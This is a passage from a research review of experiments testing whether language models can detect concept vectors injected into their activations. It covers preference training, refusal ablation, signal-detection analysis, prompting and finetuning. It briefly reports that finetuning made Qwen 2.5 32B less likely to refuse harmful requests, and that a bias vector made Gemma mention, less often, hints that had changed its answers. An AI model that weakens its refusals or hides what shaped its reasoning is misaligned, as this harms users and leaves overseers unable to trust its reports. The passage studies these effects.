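| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with the labels shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| No further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
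| SFT on the preferred answers, kept close to the starting model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

SFT on the preferred answers alone didn't help. It also failed with a restraint similar to DPO's, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Every method that succeeded contrasted preferred with rejected answers. The contrast also had to favor the preferred answers consistently. Swapping the two answers at random in about half the pairs left almost no discrimination, and swapping them in every pair gave the worst result of all.

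The OLMo model trained with SFT on the preferred answers had a higher introspection rate (4.6%) than OLMo's own DPO version (3.5%), but it also made so many false reports on controls that its answers did not distinguish them from injections. As in Gemma, much of what training added was the ability to answer "no" when nothing had been injected.

The subject of the training data mattered much less. The pairs covered eight areas, including maths, code and safety, and leaving out any one of them still gave a difference of at least 8.3 points. Training on a single area gave differences from 3.8 points (safety) to 14.9 points (multilingual text). The model evidently doesn't need examples about injected thoughts to learn to tell injection trials from controls.

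Macar and colleagues haven't identified why preference training has this effect. One possibility is that rejected answers often contain plausible claims with no basis in the prompt, so contrasting them with preferred answers teaches the model not to make such claims. That would explain the fall in false positives, but not why the model still reports real injections.

DPO also doesn't account for all of Gemma's ability. Applying it to Gemma's base model, again with OLMo's pairs, produced a difference of at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's released model. Google's post-training probably includes other stages or data that matter. The results also depended on β. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the effect in OLMo, and a β of 0.1 made Gemma slightly worse than chance.

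### Training a model out of denial

Many chat models learn to say that, as language models, they have no feelings or thoughts. A model with this habit might deny an injected thought whatever its activations contain. Macar and colleagues tested this by giving five finished chat models a little more preference training, using about 1,000 pairs per version of the experiment.

In a direct version, the preferred answers affirmed having internal states and the rejected ones denied it. In a functional version, the preferred answers claimed only states that play the same role as feelings without being felt as humans feel them. At strength 2, the functional version improved discrimination in all five models and the direct version in four. Detection rose while false positives stayed near zero. The gains were largest in Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest in OLMo.

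Two other sets of pairs changed only the style of the answers. Training the models to express surprise and delight increased detection but also sharply increased false positives. Training them to hedge had no effect. The improvement therefore came from training the models to affirm internal states, not merely from making them sound more introspective. SFT on the same answers didn't reproduce the improvement, and it often made the models report thoughts whether or not a concept had been injected.

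Refusal in general has a similar effect. In Gemma3-27B, weakening refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3% at α = 2. The average gain in discrimination at that strength ranged from almost nothing in OLMo to 33 points in Gemma.

### More sensitive, or more willing to say yes?

A model could detect more injections because it has become better at telling them from controls, or because it needs less evidence to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each trial produces internal evidence, which is higher on average when there is an injection, and that the model says yes when this evidence exceeds a threshold.

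Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for injection and control trials, measured in standard deviations. Willingness depends on how low the threshold is. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both kinds of trial, then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p of the distribution below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.5%) is about −1.96.

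With refusal weakened, Gemma's d′ is 0.353 − (−1.454) = 1.81. The original model's d′ is harder to calculate because its measured false positive rate is 0%, and z(0%) is minus infinity. The true rate is presumably small but above zero, and d′ depends heavily on how small it is.

| Model | False positive rate | z(detection rate) | z(false positive rate) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5% (assumed) | −1.237 | −2.576 | 1.34 |
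| Original | 0.05% (assumed) | −1.237 | −3.291 | 2.05 |
| Refusal weakened | 7.3% | 0.353 | −1.454 | 1.81 |

Weakening refusal made Gemma more sensitive if the original model's false-report rate was 0.5%, but less sensitive if it was 0.05%, in which case the extra detections came entirely from a lower threshold. Sensitivity would be unchanged if the original rate was about 0.12%, or one false report in roughly 850 control trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.12% would take about 2,600 control trials, even if the original model gave no false reports.

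The threshold fell to 1.5 standard deviations above the control average, from 2.6 in one case and 3.3 in the other. So on these assumptions Gemma did become more willing to say yes, but it is unclear whether its sensitivity also changed.

Knowing the exact false positive rate wouldn't fully answer the question, because the formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally on injection and control trials, which is doubtful. Gemma detects some concepts nearly always and others never, so the evidence probably varies more on injection trials. If its spread is about 16% wider on those trials and the original false positive rate was 0.05%, a change in the threshold alone would produce all four measured rates. The apparent fall in d′ from 2.05 to 1.81 would then come from the formula's assumption of equal spread.

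The concepts Gemma named don't settle the matter either. Its introspection rate rose from 4.6% to 24.1% after the change, while the share of its reports that named the right concept fell only from 43% to 38%. The extra reports were nearly as accurate as the earlier ones, so they are unlikely to have been random guesses. But a lower threshold would also let through accurate reports that the higher one had blocked.

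Researchers could compare the two versions better by recording the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" on every trial. They could then choose a false positive rate and calculate the detection rate each version would have at it. If the detection rates still differed, sensitivity must have changed.

### Telling the model that introspection is possible

Even without more training, a prompt can reveal an ability that a model doesn't normally show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. As in Vogel's experiment on the same model, they removed each vector before asking about it and measured the probability of "yes" directly.

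| Prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the experiment only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| With a document on AI introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explains how a language model can access information about its earlier states and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. It also tries to persuade the model that it can introspect, by telling it outright that claims to the contrary are wrong.

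The document seems to make the model's answer depend more closely on the injection, rather than just making the model more willing to say yes. By the formula above, d′ rises from 0.13 to 2.15. A lower threshold for saying yes could produce these rates on its own only if the evidence varied about a fifth as much on injection trials as on controls, which is implausible when the injected concepts are as different as bread and death.

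Much of the information about the injection was inside the model before it answered. Measured with the logit lens, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. The researchers suggest that post-training might have taught the model to suppress claims of detecting an injection, that this habit might come from pretraining, or that the model might default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They haven't tested any of these explanations.

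The document doesn't help every model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the detection rate and the share of control trials answered correctly, so chance is 50%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model then answered yes in 97% of control trials. In Qwen2.5-72B, it raised accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but documents on other subjects worked about as well.

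The 32-billion-parameter model also did well without accurate information. When the researchers replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% for the standard question with the document. They think explicit talk of altering a model's internals may trigger a trained denial, which vague wording avoids. But the vague question is also easier, because a model could answer it from the prominence of the concept alone, without detecting that the concept had been injected.

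### One vector that unlocks detection

Macar and colleagues also trained a bias vector for Gemma3-27B, a fixed set of numbers added to the output of one layer's MLP on every trial. They left the rest of the model unchanged. The training data covered 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injection and control trials. On injection trials, the target answer was that the model detected an injected thought about the named word. On control trials, it was that the model detected none.

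They then tested the vector on 100 concepts it hadn't been trained on. At layer 29, where it worked best, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the introspection rate by 54.7, with no false positives.

The vector is the same with and without an injection, so it can't carry information about whether a concept was injected or which one. That information must come from the model's existing computations, so the result is strong evidence that much of what detection requires was already in the model. The vector also helped with injections at layers later than its own, and the layers at which injections worked best stayed broadly the same.

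Part of the vector points towards "yes". The vector also suppresses the most important of the gates, so it may work by weakening the default "No" enough for the signal from an injection to determine the answer. A push towards "yes" alone would have increased false positives.

The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers wrote some of Gemma's replies for it and asked whether it had written them itself. With the bias vector, it recognised only 16.1% of these replies as not its own, down from 36.3%. The researchers also gave it hints that changed its answers to exam questions. With the vector, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 21.5% of cases on one set of questions, down from 37.5%, and in 19.4% on another, down from 44.6%. Its answers were also about half as long. The researchers think the vector mainly produces a more assertive style of reporting,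 probably because the target answers were short and definite.

### Finetuning for detection

Training more of the model can produce even higher detection rates. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven chat models with LoRA to report injections and name the concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others, and injected each vector at about two thirds of the model's depth, only at the last token of the prompt.

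| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the finetuned models gave a false positive in the main test. With 125 control trials, a model's actual false-positive rate could still be up to about 2.4%.

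The finetuned models learned to detect a particular family of vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made concept vectors for Gemma 2 9B by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same length. The finetuned model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors, and at most 9% of those that didn't. It also answered "no" for 94% of random vectors, but its training had included random vectors with "no" as the right answer. So the finetuned model isn't a general anomaly detector, and its results can't show whether a model without this finetuning is one.

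Finetuning also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school-level maths problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the size of the added weights by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection. Qwen 2.5 32B became less likely to refuse harmful requests after finetuning, so some of the gain in detection could come from weaker refusal instead of a new skill.

### What a trained model can't show

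A high detection rate after training shows that a model can learn the task, but not whether training uncovered an existing ability or built a new one. Success with a bias vector is better evidence of an existing ability than success with LoRA, because a bias vector is a constant set of numbers and is much less able to create a new ability.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found some evidence that finetuning redirects a process that was already present. In Gemma 2 9B, the layers after the injection turn many concept vectors towards one direction, which leads the model to report an injection. A simple formula fitted to the original model predicted how its layers transform a vector almost as well as one fitted to the finetuned model. But when they injected the vectors predicted by the first formula into the finetuned model, it didn't report them. So the original model transforms injected vectors in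 a regular way, as one would expect of any network, but this doesn't mean that it detects them.

Training also makes accurate reports weaker evidence of introspection. The usual argument for introspection assumes that a concept vector has no direct connection to the answer "yes", which is true only if the model hasn't learned one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best possible detector just compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. Finetuning can teach a model to do roughly this. Its accurate reports then wouldn't be evidence that it represents its own states, as with the simple rule about length described earlier.

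A model could also learn about the task without being trained to detect injections. Lindsey published his prompt with examples of successful answers, and the training data of later models may include them. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a document containing only the abstract of his paper and a short technical explanation substantially changed the answers. If a newer model detects more injections than Opus 4.1, some of the difference could come from training on text about the experiment.
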